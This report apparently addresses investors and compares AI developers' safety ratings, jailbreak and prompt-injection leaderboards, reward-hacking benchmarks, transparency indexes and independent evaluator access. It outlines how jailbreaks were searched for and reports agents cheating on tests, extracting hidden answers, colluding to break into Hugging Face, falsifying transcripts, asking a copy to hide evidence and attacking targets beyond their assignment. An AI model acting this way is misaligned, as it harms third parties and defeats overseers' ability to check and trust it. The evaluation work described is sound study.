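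With only five companies, two unrelated orders would agree at least this well about 12 percent of the time. The ratings also overlapped, since the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets from that month, including *Risk Identification* (2025), contain scores on criteria that closely match SaferAI's. The overlap probably didn't produce the agreement, because removing the safety frameworks domain from the July 2025 Index leaves the five companies in the same order. The correlation rises to 0.9 between SaferAI's March 2026 scores and the Summer 2026 Index. But by then the Index was openly using SaferAI's indicators, so the closer match adds little evidence that either rating is right.

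The disagreement about Meta may be more useful to an investor, because it suggests that Meta's written policy is better than its wider record. SaferAI credits Meta for describing concrete ways its models could cause a catastrophe and for detailed promises to monitor models after release. It marks Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "if deemed necessary". But AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, looks beyond written frameworks and scores companies on a broad range of safety practices. It gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, according to Stelling and colleagues.

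### A report card on an agreement

The *OpenAI Report Card* (October 2026) grades only OpenAI, against commitments that the company can't change on its own. OpenAI needed the approval of two state attorneys general to restructure its business. It agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) to keep its original non-profit in control of the new for-profit company.

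EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, probably published the Report Card. The Report Card mentions its writers' May 2026 letter to the attorney general, and the coalition sent him a letter that month. The coalition campaigns to put the non-profit's assets under the control of a charity independent of OpenAI's commercial interests, so it is unlikely to grade leniently.

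The assessment concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for board control but not their intent. The agreement gave the non-profit a year to add a director who doesn't also sit on the company's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline, but nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards. The assessment also criticises OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams over roughly two years, and questions whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the staff and resources that the agreement requires.

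Another coalition, Not For Private Gain (2026), counts 20 concessions that OpenAI made to the attorneys general. In its view, the most important one requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. This could matter to future shareholders because directors would have to leave profit out of those decisions.

### Promises to pause

Developers can change their own frameworks whenever they like. SaferAI scores companies on whether they will stop development if their safeguards aren't good enough, and Anthropic received 50 percent, the joint highest score. Anthropic had committed to pause training more capable models and mentioned withdrawing a released model as a last resort. It lost marks for vaguer wording about models already in use, promising only to "act promptly" to reduce the risk.

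SaferAI's March 2026 rating scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic had replaced that version in February 2026 with version 3.0, which no longer contains the promise to pause unilaterally, so the rating gives the company credit for a commitment it had already dropped. The rating has 65 criteria, so the average one counts for about 1.5 percent of the total. If the pause criterion has average weight, lowering Anthropic's score on it from 50 percent to 0 would reduce the company's total by about 0.8 points. That is most of its one-point lead over OpenAI, but a small reduction for giving up what may be the most consequential promise in the policy.

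Companies besides Anthropic changed their positions on pausing. The table shows how four companies' positions changed and the grades the Future of Life Institute gave their safety frameworks in Winter 2025 and Summer 2026.

| Developer | Earlier position | Later position | Framework grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | No pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor (2026) | C+ to B- |
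| OpenAI | Not to develop a model further if its risk is still "Critical" after safeguards (2023) | "Halt further development" at the Critical level, but with room to judge safeguards against those of competitors (2025) | C+ to C+ |
| Google DeepMind | To put deployment or development on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards weren't ready (2024) | May justify a release by how little risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose (2025) | C+ to C |
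| Meta | To stop development if it couldn't reduce a critical risk, though only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe (2025) | A fuller framework, with a weaker pause pledge in the Institute's judgement (2026) | D+ to C- |

The condition about Anthropic's lead comes from Semafor's February 2026 report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's earlier promise was also weaker than it looked, because version 2.2 of its safety policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed similarly dangerous models without equivalent protection.

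The companies mainly argue that if one developer stops while the others continue, the world still gets the dangerous model and the most careful company loses its influence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Inside Anthropic, supporters of the change also felt some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

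*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, explains why this reasoning is risky. A company that lowers its safeguards because a competitor did can still hurt more people. A criminal who can already get help from one unsafe model may gain little from a second, but bad health advice does more harm the more people receive it. The paper also describes how standards could collapse if one company's defection leads several others to relax their safeguards at the same time, or if each company accepts small increases in risk that nobody notices until they have added up.

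Axios reported that the reviewers of the Summer 2026 Index accused all four companies of "moving the goalposts" and said the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* also notes that some of the newer policies make action depend on what competitors do. The criticism is strong because a promise to pause barely constrains a company until its models become dangerous enough to trigger it. A company that withdraws the promise as that point approaches has received credit for it without ever having to pause.

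But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. Anthropic explained the change at length and added regular risk reports and a safety roadmap. GovAI considers these additions valuable, although they still rely largely on self-reporting. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

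Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for changes that Google DeepMind and xAI made to their safety policies. They point out that without one, outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of the three internal councils that oversaw its framework with an "appropriate governance function". In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give them unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also removed specific danger thresholds that had appeared in its draft. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability.

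### Have the ratings changed what companies do?

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that the institute's survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He noted that more than half of them now answer it, after little interest at first. He has an obvious stake in believing this, and no more companies replied in Summer 2026 than in Winter 2025.

Meta provides the best evidence that the ratings influence developers, since its fuller framework and its first reply to the survey in some time came after several poor grades. The ratings may have helped, but California and the European Union were also starting to require frameworks from large developers, so Meta would have needed to respond to the law anyway. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it was developing a plan for existential risk, but it still had an F for existential safety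 the following summer.

SaferAI's own scores suggest the opposite. None of the five companies in the table scored higher in March 2026 than in July 2025, and three scored slightly lower. xAI weakened its promises a month after SaferAI published the July ratings. The companies could also see from those ratings how to improve. According to beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, a company that copied every best practice in the industry would have scored 53 percent, while the leader scored 35. If bad publicity were enough to make companies write firmer promises, at least one of the five should have raised its score by copying some of those practices.

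California's law may encourage vaguer promises. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives the developer's lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of "will". In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and considers the relevant wording in its framework ambiguous. More precise wording would have earned a higher score from SaferAI but made that defence harder.

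## Rankings built on model tests and on counts of published results

Some organisations rank developers by testing how their models respond to attacks, because lawyers can soften the wording of a promise without changing that response. Others count the safety results that developers publish. Both approaches give investors firmer numbers than a panel's letter grades, but they cover a narrower part of what a company does.

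### How much it costs to break a model's safeguards

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, launched its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026. Its researchers had tried to make four leading models help with attacks in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A jailbreak is a way to get past a model's safeguards. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in one area, because an attacker can then reuse it for most purposes in that area.

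Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, explain how they searched for universal jailbreaks:

1. They collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500.
2. They tried every attack on each model with eight harmful requests per area. Attacks that worked on at least half of these went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half faced the full set of 72.
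3. A smaller AI model graded whether each answer complied, stayed on the subject and contained the harmful details requested.
4. They estimated what an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak.

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
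| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The expert's attacks were far more effective than the random ones. About 77 percent of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok, and about 46 percent for Gemini. The dollar figures come from the random search and assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so the ratios are more meaningful than the amounts. Claude and GPT cost at least 50 times as much to break as Gemini, and at least 240 times as much as Grok.

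FAR.AI describes the test conditions as identical, and they nearly were, but the researchers allowed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol much longer answers than Gemini. A shorter limit tends to cut off harmful material, so it can't explain why Gemini did badly.

The grader is a bigger concern, because it was an OpenAI model judging OpenAI's flagship along with the others. When people checked 600 answers, the grader had missed 23.6 percent of the successful jailbreaks. However, 200 of those answers came from the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and people found no successful jailbreaks among them. The grader therefore probably didn't miss many failures by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

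A clean result doesn't mean a model is secure. If none of 1,000 random attacks succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be more powerful. They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so their results don't show how much real help a criminal would get from Grok or Gemini.

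A model could also score perfectly by refusing everything. Scale Labs' *Fortress*, another test of dangerous requests, accounts for this because safeguards sometimes block useful answers too. FAR.AI's cost figures can't show whether a developer's safeguards drive away paying customers, which an investor would want to know.

FAR.AI didn't name a funder when it announced the leaderboard. As a non-profit, it has less to gain from the results than a company that sells security products. Commercial rankings don't always agree with FAR.AI's. Grok 4.7 comes third in one of the rankings in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. F5 Labs used different tests and a newer model than FAR.AI did, so both results may be right. Still, an investor who looked at only one would get a very different impression of xAI depending on which it was.

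### Reward hacking and prompt injection

Gray Swan, a start-up founded by two Carnegie Mellon professors, also looks at how models behave as agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 benchmarks, and models differed especially widely on two of them.

One is reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without completing the task. A model asked to fix a program might instead change the test that checks the program. According to iAfrica, which summarised TechCrunch's reporting, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1 percent.

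UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. Both closed models did worse than the open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and the Chinese developer Moonshot, which also did badly.

Small changes in wording can shift these rates a lot. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives an example of a task on which the rate was 80 percent with the original instructions. Adding "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70 percent, while asking for only methods that the task's designer probably intended raised it to 95 percent. Differences in wording could therefore easily explain the gap between Grok and Gemini Flash, but are unlikely to explain the gap between either of them and GPT-6.2 Astra.

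The other hazard is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding in 2.3 percent of cases within 15 attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon followed at 2.5 percent, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives success rates of 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the most vulnerable model.

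The number of attempts matters here. Suppose that each of the 15 has the same chance of working, regardless of what happened to the others. The chance that a single attack works is then:

- Nemotron 3.5 Super VL: 1 − (1 − 0.943)^(1/15) = about 17 percent
- Gemini 4 Argon: 1 − (1 − 0.023)^(1/15) = about 0.16 percent

On the same assumption, even Argon would have about a 79 percent chance of being compromised at least once in 1,000 attacks. Real attacks aren't independent, so this estimate is rough. But an agent that reads a company's email every day could easily face more than 15 attacks, and its safety would then depend on more than the model's resistance.

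A poor score for an open model describes the protection it starts with, because a business that runs the model on its own computers can add filters. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan and its chief scientist, thinks such businesses should know whether a model has reasonable protection by default.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes, but it earns money from the companies it tests. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the developers that use Gray Swan's services. Kolter also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks.

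The published results don't seem to favour customers or partners, since Google and xAI did worst on reward hacking and Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection. Still, OpenAI's first place on reward hacking would be more convincing if an organisation without these ties had confirmed it. Gray Swan also sells software that blocks attacks on AI models, so it benefits when potential customers worry about prompt injection.

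### Counting what Chinese developers publish

Outsiders can't test every model, so they often rely on developers to publish their own test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked how often nine large Chinese developers publish theirs. The nine include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which the AI Safety Index also grades.

According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a safety result to 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine had a result available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The other 13 presumably had some disclosure that was too general to count.

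A developer counted only if it had published a figure or a substantial finding about a subject such as harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A statement that it had trained or tested a model for safety wasn't enough. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, which describes its safety evaluations and simulated attacks in a general document. The document may accurately describe careful work, but readers can't use it to check how safe a particular model is.

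The method makes the percentage look worse because SemiAnalysis didn't apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A developer that released a model in ten sizes and published results only for the largest would get credit for one release in ten. Companies also name and divide their models differently, and SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the shares to rank them by safety. And because the count goes back to 2021, it includes many models that are poor evidence of what these developers do now.

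SemiAnalysis provided no comparable count for American companies, so the 3.6 percent figure can't show that Chinese developers publish less than American ones. Leading American developers do, however, publish system cards for some of their major models. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model covering all three of hacking, biology and loss of control, which may be more informative than the percentage.

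A developer that publishes few safety results may still have a well-behaved model. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports an older test by Holistic AI in which MiniMax M2 resisted every jailbreak attempt, as Claude did, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 resisted only 42 percent. MiniMax and Moonshot are both among the nine developers in the SemiAnalysis count. Outsiders can also supply some of the missing results. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested how easily attackers could hijack agents running on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for which Z.ai had reported no agent security results.

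### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a broader measure of openness that covers both American and Chinese companies. It scores developers out of 100, using 100 indicators of what they disclose about their training data, their models, and how people use those models after release. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce it, and the latest edition appears to be from December 2025.

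Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives its 13 companies an average score of 41, down 17 points from 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14.

Four companies new to the index account for roughly half of the 17-point fall in the average disclosure score from 58. All four scored below average, with DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26, and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. Subtracting their combined 86 points from the total of about 533 for all 13 companies leaves an average of about 50 for the other nine.

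The researchers also made several indicators harder to satisfy and added new ones, so a company could lose points without becoming more secretive. This makes it hard to tell how much of the remaining drop reflects a change in behaviour. The fall in participation is better evidence that companies became less open. Only 30 percent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, compared with 74 percent in 2024. Anthropic and Mistral both prepared reports in 2024, but the researchers had to compile theirs in 2025.

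One of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team had finalised the scores before then, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

A high score shows that a company discloses a lot, including information that has little to do with accidents. A developer could earn points for openly describing a model that fails every safety test. But the index can also point to risks that investors can't assess. Most companies disclose little about their training data, including its copyright status and licences, so a shareholder may have no way to judge how exposed a company is to claims from authors and artists.

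### Why Google does well on one ranking and badly on another

Google's results vary more than those of most developers:

| What the test or rating covers | Google model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice (AI Safety Index) | Company as a whole | C, third of nine developers |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (FAR.AI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Universal jailbreak for about $278 |
| Resistance to prompt injection (Gray Swan) | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3 percent, the best result |
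| Reward hacking (Gray Swan) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 percent, the highest reported rate |
| Openness about basic model information (Transparency Index) | Gemini 2.5 | No points |

These results are compatible, partly because they concern different models. Argon may well cheat less than Flash, but OpenAI and Anthropic models fill the top seven places in the reward-hacking ranking, so Google's highest-ranked model is eighth at best. The two hazards also need different protections. Training a model to ignore instructions hidden in a web page won't necessarily stop it from taking shortcuts on a programming task.

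The table also mixes three quantities. Practice is what a company does to keep its models safe, such as testing them before release and fixing the problems it finds. Behaviour is how a particular model responds under particular conditions. Openness is how much the company reveals about both. A careful company can still release a model with a serious weakness, and a model can resist attacks well even if its developer is secretive. For example, VentureBeat found no figure for prompt injection in Google's documents on Gemini 3, yet Google's later models ranked best at resisting it.

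An investor who expects to hold a share for years mainly needs to know about a developer's safety practice, because developers replace their models often. All four developers whose models FAR.AI tested in July already have newer ones on Gray Swan's tracker. Practice is also the hardest of the three for outsiders to observe, so tests of successive models are probably the best available substitute for observing it directly.

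On that evidence, the jailbreak results look fairly persistent. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had also withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. Grok 4.3 was vulnerable and Grok 4.5 still is, although xAI eliminated the universal jailbreaks in biology between the two versions. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says that defences already exist for every weakness it found and that other developers are using them. If so, a model's failure on the test is evidence about its developer's priorities.

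Prompt injection results have been less stable. In an earlier competition run by Gray Swan, 464 people attacked 13 models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable. Attacks on it succeeded 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Unlike the tracker, the competition counted an attack only if the agent also hid what it had done. Even so, Google's move from last place to first suggests that one bad result is a poor guide to how a company's later models will do.

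Model behaviour matters more to an investor looking a few quarters ahead, especially in the models that bring in the most revenue. Prompt injection can harm the customer who pays for the agent, which gives businesses a reason to choose a safer supplier. Jailbreaks mostly endanger other people, so a developer may lose little from them unless a court or government steps in. FAR.AI suggests governments could require its minimum standard for safeguards when they buy AI. A developer whose model failed to meet the standard could then lose public contracts even if nobody had misused the model.

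## What independent evaluators learn from private access to models

Anyone can test a released model, but outsiders can't normally see how a developer's staff use newer, unreleased models, or what the staff do when those models misbehave. To see this, outsiders need private access, meaning access to models, settings, logs or documents that the developer doesn't give the public. Government institutes get some private access, and so do a few small organisations, mostly non-profits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

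The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says outside assessments can, in suitable cases, confirm a company's safety claims and add expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for them on the grounds that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims are accurate, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts do. Investors who read a safety scorecard also lack reliable ways to judge those claims.

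### Levels of access

Developers combine different kinds of access, but they run roughly from the least private to the most:

- Public interface: The evaluator uses the model as a customer would. This shows how a released model behaves, but only after release, and a refusal can hide what the model is able to do.
- Early version: The evaluator gets a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved during training, and can report problems while there is still time to fix them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as versions close to launch.
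- Safeguards off: The evaluator gets a version that doesn't refuse. This separates what a model can't do from what it merely won't do, and gives an idea of how much harm could follow if the safeguards failed.
- Visible reasoning: The evaluator reads the working that a model writes out before it answers. This can show that a model planned to cheat, or had noticed that it was in a test.
- Internal logs and documents: The evaluator sees records of incidents, monitoring and the company's own risk analysis. These concern the company's conduct as much as the model's.
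- Embedded staff: The evaluator's employees work inside the company for weeks or months. They can follow a model through training, ask staff questions, and look for problems that nobody thought to put in a document.

For its review of a pilot risk report by Anthropic, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For a later review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its February 2026 risk report. It also read a draft of an internal review of the report and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

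Access is very uneven across the industry. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested without the developers' involvement. Investors in Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX have much less of this kind of evidence.

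### Who pays, and who can edit

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it model access and tokens, the units developers charge by. It can afford to turn down fees. In August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months.

Other evaluators' financial ties are harder to establish. The AI Safety Index's evidence covers OpenAI's offer to pay its testers but not Anthropic's arrangements, so investors can't use it to compare how much developers pay their evaluators.

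The right to publish may matter more than the money. Some contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Some assessments also have an exit clause. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), such a clause may encourage developers to take part, but it also lets them keep bad findings from the public, who learn only that a review took place.

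Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to better terms for METR's Frontier Risk Report. They gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of incidents in the report in which agents misbehaved, across all the major AI companies. The terms were still imperfect, because METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

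An evaluator who has read a developer's full report can also say whether the cuts in the public version are reasonable. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, assessing how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were sound.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or 270?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, an estimate of the length of task that a model completes half the time. Its researchers give the model more than 100 coding tasks and record how long each takes a skilled person, from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

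In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR access to both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without safeguards, along with the model's raw reasoning. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In this test, cheating means exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

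The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is so high mainly because few informative long tasks were left after METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

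METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared, so it was relying partly on the company it was evaluating.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents from its own use of Sol, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from this, because if OpenAI could catch these fairly obvious failures and was willing to report them, it would probably also notice something worse. But METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection, and a test before release can't determine whether they have.

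This complicates a seemingly good result for OpenAI, the very low rate of reward hacking on Gray Swan's tracker for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The two results come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable. OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem, but the newer model may also be better at recognising tests. Someone with access to OpenAI's internal logs could check whether it also cheats less in ordinary work, which a public leaderboard can't show.

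OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR says the review didn't change the report's conclusions and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Six days investigating the Hugging Face break-in

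In July 2026, the month after METR published its report on Sol, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

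The evaluators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were using an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents worked out how to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept the cheated answers. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents were apparently trying to understand how the scoring software worked.

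Hugging Face, which reported the attack to the police, could see only what the agents did on its own systems. The campaign group Not For Private Gain counts more than 17,000 individual actions in the attack. The investigators, however, could read what the agents had written to each other and to themselves, which is how they established that hundreds of agents had cooperated and why.

The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 7 to 13 July. The investigators had planned a two-day visit, and OpenAI invited them back twice when that wasn't enough. They couldn't question the unreleased model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had closed off access to it. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on OpenAI's models to analyse it, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. Internal logs are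 among the best evidence an outsider can get, but the agents under investigation had falsified about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined.

An unreleased model did most of the damage in the break-in, so the incident doesn't prove METR wrong about Sol. But the unreleased model's role may worry an investor more, because a developer could publish a thorough system card for every model it sells and still have its worst accident with a model that has none. Such an accident can also be expensive, and California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in.

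### Simulated attacks in a government laboratory

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous hacking activity switched off. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment through software that the targets relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

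The comparison suggests that the newer model was more than four times as likely as the older one to overstep its instructions when nothing stopped it. Customers shouldn't expect to see this in three of every ten tasks, because they use Astra with the filters on and mostly for other work. Better filters could hide the increase from anyone who tested only the public version.

The AI Security Institute does this work to inform governments, not investors. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are.

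### Do developers act on the findings?

Outside evaluation makes a company safer only if the company does something with the results. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had:

1. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings.
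2. They kept the 211 findings that reported a problem with an identifiable model or developer and might amount to a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.
3. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
4. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding.

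They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86 percent). Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, but took binding action in only one case.

In the 86 percent figure, a developer counts as not having responded if it fixes a weakness quietly or announces the fix without crediting the people who found it, so the figure is not the share of problems that companies ignored. The improvement that FAR.AI saw in Grok's biology safeguards, for example, would count as a response only if xAI had publicly tied it to an outside finding. Companies have reasons to stay quiet, since describing a fix can help attackers and admitting a fault can help someone who wants to sue.

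But companies would need to have made many undisclosed fixes for the overall picture to be good. Even if they had secretly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 would remain, or 43 percent of all significant findings. Investors would also find it hard to tell an undisclosed fix from no fix.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes requiring companies to document what they did about each problem and submit this to the evaluator and a supervising body. The evaluator would then test again, partly to check that the correction hadn't broken something else. Developers could adopt this without waiting for a law, and investors would probably learn more from it than from another round of first-time tests.

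### The September pledges and what followed

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place staff use a model.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman each promised to admit embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord on independent assessment.

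Anthropic began embedded evaluation with a business partner. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as the lead evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

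The bigger dispute was over what evaluators could publish. Both developers still wanted strict control over this on 5 October, according to Reuters' sources, although Amodei had promised evaluators freedom from editorial control. Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The six-member team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent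 chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because the evaluators may also work for other developers.

OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as participants. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its role closer to a contractor's than an inspector's.

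Publication terms differ considerably between evaluators, even at the same company:

| Evaluator | Work | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
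| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months studying whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
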